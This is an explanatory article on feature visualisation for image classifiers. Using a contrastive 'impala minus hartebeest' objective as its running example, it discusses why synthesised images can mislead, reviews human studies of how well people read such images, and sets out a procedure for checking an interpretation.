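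The bridge error has better support, because it also appeared in ImageNet's own viaduct photographs. The objective named only "steel arch bridge", yet the search led to pictures of viaducts. A researcher could use such a search to discover which classes a network confuses, without guessing the other class in advance.

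## Why an image can meet the objective and still mislead

Many of the digit images synthesised to make two networks disagree met that objective almost perfectly, yet people saw no digit in them. An image for "impala minus hartebeest" can likewise meet its objective without showing anything people recognise. It can also look convincing and still give a false idea of how the network separates the two antelopes.

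### Patterns too faint to see

The tiny, uncoordinated changes that can raise a single unit without forming any shape can also move the margin between two classes. If no colour value $x_p$ changes by more than $\epsilon$, the margin can change by up to roughly

$$\epsilon \sum_p \left|\frac{\partial (a_i - a_j)}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

CaffeNet's input has 154,587 colour values. Suppose each value ranges from 0 to 1 and the gradient has an average size of 0.01 per value. Changing every value by 1/255, which nobody would notice, could shift the margin by about 6, enough to turn even odds between the two classes into about 400 to 1. Adversarial examples depend on this effect, and a search that starts from noise can build up the same kind of pattern.

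In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues write that a long enough search usually reveals some of what the unit detects, although fine patterns dominate the image. Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was when they tuned their generator-based method in 2016.

Contrast probably makes the problem worse for similar classes, though nobody appears to have measured this. Impalas and hartebeests both have tan coats and slender legs, so these features hardly affect the margin between their logits, which leaves fewer visible features that can increase it. A faint pattern can increase the margin either by raising the impala logit or by lowering the hartebeest logit. On the other hand, a pattern that raises both logits equally no longer improves the objective.

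The usual remedy is to shift and rescale the image during the search. It also helps to blur the finished image slightly and measure the margin again. A sharp drop suggests that fine patterns were responsible, but the network may also use fine texture in photographs, such as the grain of a coat. Blurring some impala photographs by the same amount would help to distinguish these cases. If their margins change little while the synthesised image's margin drops sharply, the synthesised image probably relies on something that plays little part in ordinary classification. Switching to an adversarially trained network would give cleaner pictures, but they would describe a different network, which may separate the antelopes differently.

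### Beyond the range of photographs

A visible feature can also mislead if the search makes it far stronger than it ever is in a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) report in *Don't trust your eyes* a large gap between the activations from synthesised images and those from natural images.

A feature that matters little in photographs can dominate a synthesised image if the search can push its activation far beyond the range seen in photographs. For example, horns might count towards the margin with a weight of 1 and reach an activation of 10 in photographs, while a ripple in the coat has a weight of 4 but never exceeds 0.5. In photographs, horns then add up to 10 to the margin and the ripple at most 2. If the search can push the ripple to 20 but the horns only to 12, the ripple supplies 80 of the 92 points, and the picture will be mostly ripple. The network would respond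 that way to the synthesised image, but not to any photograph.

Contrast increases this risk, because the shared features that often dominate a single logit cancel in the margin and leave the search to exaggerate smaller ones. The margin also has no natural stopping point. One could aim for an ordinary margin instead of the highest possible one, by maximising

$$-\bigl(a_i(x) - a_j(x) - m\bigr)^2$$

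where $m$ is the typical margin on correctly classified photographs of impalas. This controls only the total, so a few hidden units could still be far out of range while others compensate. Comparing each hidden channel with its range on photographs would reveal that.

Existing methods limit the activations in other ways. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues clipped every number in the generator's code to between zero and three standard deviations of its values on real images. The code imitates one of CaffeNet's hidden layers, so clipping also tends to keep that layer within its usual range, although the generated image may not reproduce the code exactly. *Probing the Probes* (2025) synthesises images for directions that represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse", and scores them by cosine similarity, which ignores the overall strength of the activations. This solves only part of the problem,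 because the search still needs random transformations to keep the images natural.

VITAL, from Görgün and colleagues, compares the distributions of activations directly. It sorts a channel's activations over all positions in the image, does the same for real photographs, and penalises the squared differences between the two sorted lists. The penalty discourages an image crowded with horns because it would produce more high values in a horn-detecting channel than real photographs do.

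For two kinds of antelope, however, matching photographs would also reproduce the whole animal and the savannah behind it. Görgün and colleagues address a similar problem with hidden units. A unit that responds to a bird's beak may appear to be associated with grass because many of the bird photographs contain grass. They therefore weight each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the target unit. Weighting by relevance to the margin might suit confusable classes, but they did not test this.

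### A different route through the network

An image meant to explain how a network handles photographs of a class should activate roughly the same units as those photographs do, in the middle of the network as well as at the end. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, using the 2017 Fourier method to make images for its class units.

1. Choose ten classes at random and synthesise ten images for each.
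2. Record every layer's activations for these images and for ImageNet photographs, leaving out photographs that the network misclassifies.
3. For many pairs of images, calculate the rank correlation between their activations in each layer.
4. Rescale the results so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes.

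The synthesised images scored close to 0 for similarity in about the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activations for a synthesised cat differed from those for a photograph of a cat about as much as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third, and two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The synthesised images have unusual colours and textures, so it is unsurprising that the earliest layers process them differently from natural images. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but they expected more similarity in the middle layers, which respond to things like parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

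The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. The correlation covers a whole layer, including many units that have little to do with the class, so an image could match on the few units that matter and differ on the rest. The experiment also used only one network and one method, and Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks may give different results. They describe the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an image, so a high score would not show that an image can be trusted either.

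A contrastive image would probably do worse on this check even if it were accurate, because it is meant to leave out the features that impalas and hartebeests share, and every photograph of an impala contains them. The zero point is also unsuitable for classes that are easily confused. Photographs of hartebeests probably resemble photographs of impalas much more than pictures of pizza do, so an image could score well above 0 without showing anything specific to impalas. Setting the zero at the similarity between impala and hartebeest photographs would be more informative.

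There appears to be no direct published reply to Geirhos and colleagues. One of the two ways forward they see is to move away from activation maximisation, as VITAL later did. But VITAL's objective rewards activations like those of real photographs, so a good score on the check would partly reflect what the method optimises.

The other approach is to build networks that compute simpler functions, though the researchers call their evidence for this very preliminary. They used 84 hidden units that people had already tried to interpret from synthesised images. Units tended to be easier to interpret when the gradient changed direction less over the first few steps of the search, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the change in direction and people's scores. How far the whole search strayed from a straight line showed no relationship to the scores.

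Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

### Many images for one margin

Many different images can have the same margin between two classes. The last hidden layer of a ResNet50 has 2,048 activations, and the margin changes along only one direction in that space. The activations can change along the 2,047 perpendicular directions without affecting the margin. Many different images can also produce the same activations.

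Maximising the margin between the impala and hartebeest logits leaves the image as many free directions as maximising the impala logit alone, but different features are free to vary. Leaving out the antelope's body lowers the impala logit but has little or no effect on the margin, so maximising the margin may produce a whole animal, a herd or a pair of horns floating in the air. Each run shows only one of these, and a viewer who sees a herd may wrongly conclude that the network uses the number of animals to tell impalas from hartebeests.

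The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* offers a partial remedy. For each image in a batch, the program calculates a table $G$ that records how strongly each pair of channels responds at the same positions, added up over the whole image. The search then also maximises

$$-\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \cos(G_a, G_b)$$

where the sum runs over pairs of images and the cosine compares their tables. Because each table ignores position, moving the horns from left to right doesn't count as a difference, whereas changing their texture does. If every image in the batch reaches a similar margin, a feature that appears in all of them is a better candidate for what separates the classes than one that appears in only a few. It could still be something that the recipe adds every time.

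For the same reason, agreement between runs is weak evidence. *Probing the Probes* compares images for two kinds of concept direction, one learned from labels for whole pictures and the other from outlined objects, and finds the images largely consistent. The two directions may capture the same feature, but both sets of images came from the same search procedure, which may produce similar patterns for slightly different targets. Starting the search from photographs of different scenes would be a harder test than starting it from different random noise.

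### Many networks for one pair of images

Conversely, two networks can separate the classes differently and still produce the same images. If the search succeeds, the image for impala minus hartebeest has the highest possible margin and the image for hartebeest minus impala has the lowest. Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing these two images, even with their exact scores, guarantees very little about how the network scores the images in between.

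A small example, adapted from a case in their proofs, shows why. The strength of the horns is $h$ and the length of the face is $f$, each between 0 and 1. Network A has a margin of $-4 + 9h - f$, and network B has a margin of $4 + h - 9f$. A network classifies the image as "impala" when its margin is positive.

| Picture | Margin in A | Margin in B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong horns, short face | 5 | 5 |
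| Weak horns, long face | −5 | −5 |
| Strong horns, long face | 4 | −4 |
| Weak horns, short face | −4 | 4 |

Networks A and B give the same two contrastive images with the same scores, but A relies almost entirely on the horns and B almost entirely on the face, and they disagree about any animal with strong horns and a long face. A person looking at the two synthesised images would probably conclude that both features matter. Measuring the margin on one more picture with both features would distinguish the networks.

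The general theorem covers functions that turn an image into a number between 0 and 1. The margin fits this description after rescaling, since pixel values are limited. The reader knows the images $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ that give the lowest and highest values, along with the values themselves, and has to predict $f(x)$ for other images. Always guessing halfway between the two values can never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem establishes that no other rule is guaranteed to do better. For any function $f$ in the classes it covers and any rule $D$ for making predictions from the two images, some function $f'$ in the same class has the same two extremes and satisfies

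$$\max_x \bigl|f'(x) - D(x)\bigr| \ \geq\ \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof compares two functions along a line from the image with the lowest value to the image with the highest. One function stays at the minimum until the midpoint and then rises to the maximum, while the other reaches the maximum by the midpoint and stays there. At the midpoint they differ by the full range, so any single prediction must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them. For the two antelopes, the switch from "hartebeest" to "impala" could therefore come almost anywhere between the two synthesised images.

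Knowing that the function is a neural network that fits its training data as well as possible does not tell the reader which of these two functions it is. A large enough network can compute either one exactly, and each is the best fit for some set of data. The reader cannot even be sure whether a new image's score is closer to the top or to the bottom. Linear functions of more than one input can have the same problem, as the antelope example shows.

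The extremes do determine the function if it is constant, or linear with a single input. A known limit on how quickly the function can change may also help, but only if the limit is tight.

These results concern worst-case guarantees. They require the prediction to hold for every possible input, including static, and assume the reader has neither photographs nor intermediate images from the search, though someone studying an ordinary classifier usually has both. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people can predict some units' responses better than chance from synthesised images, but argue that people can't tell from the images whether a given unit is one of those. They leave open whether training on ordinary photographs tends to produce networks for which the images are a good guide.

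### What the image prior supplies

The theorem assumes that the search finds the true extremes. With an image prior it usually finds a compromise, in which the classifier's gradient and the prior's gradient balance:

$$\nabla (a_i - a_j) = -\nabla \log p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the prior assigns to the image, with any weighting left out. If the margin does not depend on some feature, the left side is zero in that direction, and the prior alone determines how the feature looks. In a contrastive search this applies to everything that affects the two logits equally, so contrast tends to increase how much of the image the prior determines. A viewer cannot tell from the finished image which parts came from the prior alone.

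Olah and colleagues arrange priors on a spectrum from weak to strong. Weak priors, such as penalties on fine patterns, are less likely to introduce misleading correlations, but the images they give are less like the ones the network normally sees. Strong priors give realistic images, which may contain things that come from the prior rather than the classifier. For example, a generator trained on ImageNet, unlike a smoothness penalty, contains information about which features occur together, so it may add a reddish coat to lyre-shaped horns. MACO, from Fel and colleagues, falls between these extremes. It takes wave magnitudes from photographs, but these contain no shapes, so they could not add features such as horns.

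The same picture can support different conclusions depending on the prior. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues argued that grass in an image synthesised for "lawn mower" is evidence that the unit responds to grass. This inference is reasonable if the prior only smooths the image, but less convincing with their own generator, which was trained on images in which lawn mowers are often on grass.

Researchers knew that an image could meet the objective and still mislead, so they trained networks on ordinary classes together with altered copies. For one network, they reordered the copies' colour channels from red, green and blue to blue, red and green, which turns grass blue and a blue sky red. Although the generator had learned only from ordinary photographs, the images synthesised for the altered classes had the swapped colours, and those for the ordinary classes usually had realistic colours.

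The generator was the same for both groups of classes, so the classifier must have caused the change in colour. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this makes synthesised images useful for debugging. If a programming error feeds a network images with swapped channels, synthesised images would reveal it even if accuracy scores did not. They still list the origin of visible features as an open problem and warn that a powerful prior may make images more misleading.

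A picture of an antelope could still mislead despite this check. The check shows that the generator can draw something unnatural when doing so strongly increases the classifier's response, but not that the generator adds nothing of its own when the response is barely affected. Swapping the channels also changes nearly every pixel, and the network had to distinguish each class from an otherwise identical copy, so the pressure to show the altered colours was unusually strong. Two kinds of antelope, by contrast, may differ only in the head. The images were also judged by eye, with no measure of how accurately they reproduced the alteration.

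A closer test would add one small mark, such as a white spot on the flank, to the photographs of one class and train a network to tell the marked photographs from unmarked copies. The contrastive image should then show the spot and no other consistent difference. Any other difference that kept appearing would have to come from the search or the prior.

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues reported results for a network trained on only a tenth of the ImageNet photographs. It classified 20.2 per cent of new photographs correctly, against 57.4 per cent for the fully trained network. Its synthesised images were worse but still recognisable, which suggests that the generator can contribute a lot to how recognisable an image is. A recognisable image is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier works.

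A generator can also hide a difference. This one drew the faces of people and animals poorly when Nguyen and colleagues used it for hidden units. If the network relied on the hartebeest's long face, the image might not show it clearly. Image quality also fell as the network's design differed more from that of CaffeNet, on which the generator was based. A difference between the antelope images from two networks could therefore reflect how well the generator suits each network.

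Images made with a strong prior are more persuasive when they show something we wouldn't expect the prior to produce. The 2019 survey describes a search for images that would make a captioning network output a sentence about a bird sitting on a branch. The resulting images contained branches but no birds, which suggested that the network could mention a bird without seeing one. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this by editing the bird out of a real photograph, for which the network still mentioned a bird.

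### When the labels overlap

Even a search that represented the network perfectly could mislead, because the network may have learned a difference in how people labelled the photographs rather than between the animals in them. Nguyen and colleagues noticed in 2016 that the classes with the lowest accuracy still produced clear, recognisable images. They suggested that the network was confusing pairs of very similar classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". ImageNet's class names also include the pairs "missile" and "projectile, missile", and "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit".

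For such pairs, the training loss has a predictable effect. Suppose that a fraction $q(x)$ of the photographs that look like $x$ carry label $i$ and the rest carry label $j$. The softmax loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match those fractions, which makes the margin

$$a_i - a_j = \log \frac{q(x)}{1 - q(x)}$$

If the two labels were assigned by coin toss, no visual difference separates the classes, and the ideal margin is zero for every image. The search will still return a picture, built from accidental features the network has memorised. If the labels follow some habit of the annotators, the margin reflects that habit. For example, if 80 per cent of the photographs showing a person's face are labelled "sunglasses" and 20 per cent "sunglass", the face alone gives a margin of about 1.4 in favour of "sunglasses". A contrastive image may therefore show a face even though the glasses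 in the two classes are identical.

This problem gets much worse when the objective subtracts one class's logit from the other's. An image synthesised for either class alone would show a pair of sunglasses and mislead nobody. The subtraction cancels the sunglasses and leaves only the features that correlated with the choice of label.

Mistaken labels have a similar effect, which depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. If annotators had mislabelled a random 5 per cent of the photographs of each antelope, the ideal margin for an obvious impala would be limited to about 2.9, but the same features would still separate the classes. Systematic mistakes can change which features separate them. Female impalas have no horns, but both sexes of hartebeest do. If annotators had mistaken many of the hornless impalas for another species, the remaining photographs would make horns count more heavily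 towards "impala" than they should. The long horns in CaffeNet's impala images would then partly reflect those labels. There is no evidence that this happened, but we could not rule it out from the images alone.

Someone who knows the animals could check for this by relabelling a sample of photographs from both classes without seeing the original labels. If the network's margin follows the original labels where the two sets of labels disagree, the network has learned something about the annotation. For pairs such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", this check is worth doing before synthesising any images, since there may be no visual difference to explain.

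## What people can read from such images, and how to check a reading

A person can misread a synthesised image even when two classes differ visibly and the image shows the difference. Several groups have tested how well people read images that strongly activate a unit by asking them to predict how the unit will respond to new ones. The results give little reason to trust a reading based on a synthesised image alone.

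### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested channels of InceptionV1. In the standard version, a participant saw nine images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible. These reference images were either synthesised with the 2017 Fourier recipe or taken from ImageNet. The participant then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the channel strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

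The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | No reference images | Synthesised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 10 people | near 50 | 82 | 92 |
| Second experiment, 23 people | – | 72 | 91 |
| Second experiment, one reference image instead of 18 | – | 64 | 73 |

People were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. Participants who already knew about convolutional networks did no better than the others. Seeing weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones tended to help, which is a good reason to publish a contrast in both directions.

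Borowski and colleagues defend using photographs as test images because people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images, though this might seem to give photographs an unfair advantage. The same is true of the two antelopes. But a participant can choose correctly without knowing which feature of the photographs the channel responds to.

### Predicting the effect of a patch

Synthesised images are supposed to isolate the cause of an activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch in a different place. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so chance was again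 50 per cent.

Among the experiment's 323 crowdworkers, those who had seen synthesised images were right 67 per cent of the time. Those who had seen photographs did about equally well, so photographs no longer had an advantage. People with no reference images scored 60 per cent. Two simple rules that ignore the unit, keeping the main object visible and covering the plainer area, each scored 63 per cent. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so inattention doesn't explain the low scores.

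People tended to do better when the two patches differed more in their effect on the unit. This suggests they would do worse with similar classes, where a single feature may change the margin only slightly.

Fel and colleagues used the same task with class units in VGG16, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Of the 174 participants, those who saw MACO images chose correctly more often than those who saw images from the Fourier recipe. Participants who saw the Fourier images did not do significantly better than those who saw no images. The transformer was the hardest network to predict. Görgün and colleagues also used predictions about covered images to compare VITAL with other methods. Fel and colleagues' study is closest to the antelope problem because its units were classes, but each image raised one class without suppressing a rival.

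### Less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, again asked people to choose between two photographs, this time with more than 1,900 participants and 767 units from nine networks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time. Synthesised images helped less in every network where the researchers tried both. The comparison leaves out vision transformers, because the synthesis method did not produce coherent images for them. Synthesised images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped more than those from an ordinary one, but far less than photographs.

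For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by drawing the strongly activating test photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Such a photograph still activates the unit more than 99 per cent of photographs do, but accuracy with synthesised images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. Photographs that a network assigns to one of two antelope classes by only a small margin are even further from the extremes that a contrastive image shows.

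### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some of the earlier scores were probably too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-photograph task with photographs as references, but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range. These replacements carry almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50 per cent. They scored 60.0 per cent on a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on a vision transformer. People could still use the weakly activating references to rule out the test photograph that resembled them.

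Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants couldn't solve by ruling out a wrong photograph. After studying a feature, participants either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The results cover 377 people and sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. On a scale where chance is 50, the typical clicking score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs. Yet people describing DINOv2's features were more confident, on average, than those describing any other network's. Participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so we can't tell how much the synthesised image contributed.

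Researchers are also trying to replace participants with automated measures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts the example images for a unit into vectors, then calculates from them how clear the images' common theme is and whether they have several distinct meanings. User studies compared these measures with human judgement, and the measures can cover far more units than any experiment with people. However, images for "impala minus hartebeest" could have an obvious common theme, such as dry grass supplied by the prior, that has no effect on the network's choice.

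### An experiment on two similar classes

None of these studies tested whether people who see a contrastive image can predict which of two similar classes a network will choose. Borowski and colleagues list combinations of units as a subject for future work.

The existing tasks would need changes. If a network classifies 90 per cent of antelope photographs correctly, a participant who knows the animals can score 90 per cent by naming the species and ignoring the synthesised images. Using equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified photographs would reduce that score to 50 per cent. Including only photographs for which impala and hartebeest are the network's two most probable classes would also help, since other errors have little to do with the contrast between these two.

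*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives a suitable measure of how much an explanation helps people predict a network's behaviour on held-out cases:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

By this measure, synthesised images added 7 percentage points in the 2021 patch test. An antelope experiment would need one group that sees no images, one that sees contrastive images, and one that sees images made for each class separately. Only a comparison of the last two groups would show whether subtracting the rival class helps.

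### A procedure for checking a reading

Without such an experiment, researchers have to check each reading on its own. The steps below combine controls from these studies with others that address known faults of synthesised images.

1. Repeat the search over several seeds and values of $\lambda$, in both directions, and keep every image. Many different images can meet the same objective, and a feature that appears at only one value of $\lambda$ may be an accident of how much the subtraction removed. Someone who doesn't know which class each image favours should count how often the feature appears.

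2. Record the logits of all the classes for every image. The objective contains only two of them, so a third class may rank first. The record also shows whether the margin is far larger than it is for photographs.

3. Hold the prior fixed and change the classifier. A second ordinary network is a weak comparison, because it may have learned to use the same feature. It is better to use one that cannot have learned the difference. To make one, assign the two class labels at random to the photographs of both animals and retrain only the last layer. Do this several times, and synthesise images from each version with $\lambda = 1$. A feature that keeps appearing in them does not come from a learned difference between the animals.

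4. State the supposed difference in words before testing it. Say which class the feature favours, how large the effect should be and what result would refute the claim. A vague reading can fit almost any result, and the DINOv2 scores show that confidence is a poor guide. Several people should also describe the images independently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests measuring their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

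5. Add and remove the feature in real photographs, and measure the margin each time. Any patch also hides something and creates new edges, so each edit needs a control patch of the same size, like the black patch in the grass test on huskies.

6. Measure the effect again on held-out photographs that played no part in the earlier steps and that cover the whole range of margins. It is easy to fit a claim to the photographs that suggested it. A synthesised image can also look meaningful when the unit plays no part in classification. Geirhos and colleagues found 156 channels in a ResNet-50 that never became active on any ImageNet training photograph. They visualised five such channels, and the images had no obvious differences from those of active channels.

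### A hypothetical check of the horns

In an invented example, a researcher looks at some images for impala minus hartebeest and concludes that the network distinguishes impala from hartebeest by the horns.

The researcher runs ten seeds at each of four values of $\lambda$, in both directions, which gives 80 images. Long, lyre-shaped horns appear in 33 of the 40 images for impala minus hartebeest and in 6 of the 40 for the reverse. Horns that appeared at only one value of $\lambda$, or equally often in both directions, would have counted against the claim.

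"Gazelle" ranks first by logit for 9 of the 33 images with horns. If it had ranked first for nearly all of them, the horns would look more like a gazelle feature, and the images would be poor evidence of what makes the network choose "impala". The margin averages 15 in the synthesised images and 6 in photographs of male impalas, so the search may have exaggerated the horns.

Next, the researcher retrains the last layer five times with random antelope labels and synthesises ten images from each version. Lyre-shaped horns appear in 4 of the 50 images. If they had appeared in most of the images, the generator would probably be adding them to any antelope, and the original count of 33 would not be useful evidence.

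The researcher can now make the claim more precise: "Lyre-shaped horns favour 'impala'. Covering them in photographs of male impalas lowers the margin by at least 3, and by more than covering the face." The researcher needs to say which class the horns favour because female impalas lack horns. A network could instead treat horns as evidence for "hartebeest", and the original wording would fit that network too. Five people who don't know the class names then describe how the two sets of images differ, and four mention the horns. If most had mentioned only the face, that would have counted against the reading.

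The researcher then covers parts of 60 photographs of male impalas, using patches of the same size.

| Part covered | Average margin |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 |
| Background beside the head | 5.7 |
| Horns | 3.6 |
| Face | 2.9 |

Covering the background lowers the margin by 0.3. Subtracting that leaves a drop of 2.1 for the horns and 2.8 for the face. The horns do favour "impala", but both predictions about the size of their effect failed, since the drop is less than 3 and less than the drop for the face.

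The researcher also tries adding the feature to photographs of hartebeests, which have an average margin of −5.0. Replacing their horns with an impala's raises the average to −3.4, while replacing them with another hartebeest's, as a control for the traces of pasting, raises it only to −4.9. This supports the stated direction, although the average is still well on the hartebeest side. If both kinds of horns had raised the margin equally, even the direction would be in doubt.

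ImageNet's validation set contains only 50 photographs per class, so for the last step the researcher collects 200 new photographs of impalas, half of them male. Covering the males' horns lowers the margin by 2.0 and covering the face lowers it by 2.7, with the effect of the control patch subtracted. If the effect of the horns had disappeared in the new photographs, the researcher would have had to abandon the weaker claim as well.

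In the new photographs, without any editing, males have an average margin of 6.1 and hornless females 5.6. This small gap counts against the idea that the network depends on horns to recognise an impala. It doesn't contradict the patch results, because a patch over the horns looks nothing like a bare head. A bare head may even raise the margin slightly, since adult hartebeests have horns. The females may also appear in larger herds or different surroundings. To separate these explanations, the researcher could digitally remove the horns from photographs of males and fill in the background. If the margin stayed close to 6.1, most of the drop of 2.0 would have come from the patch rather than the missing horns.
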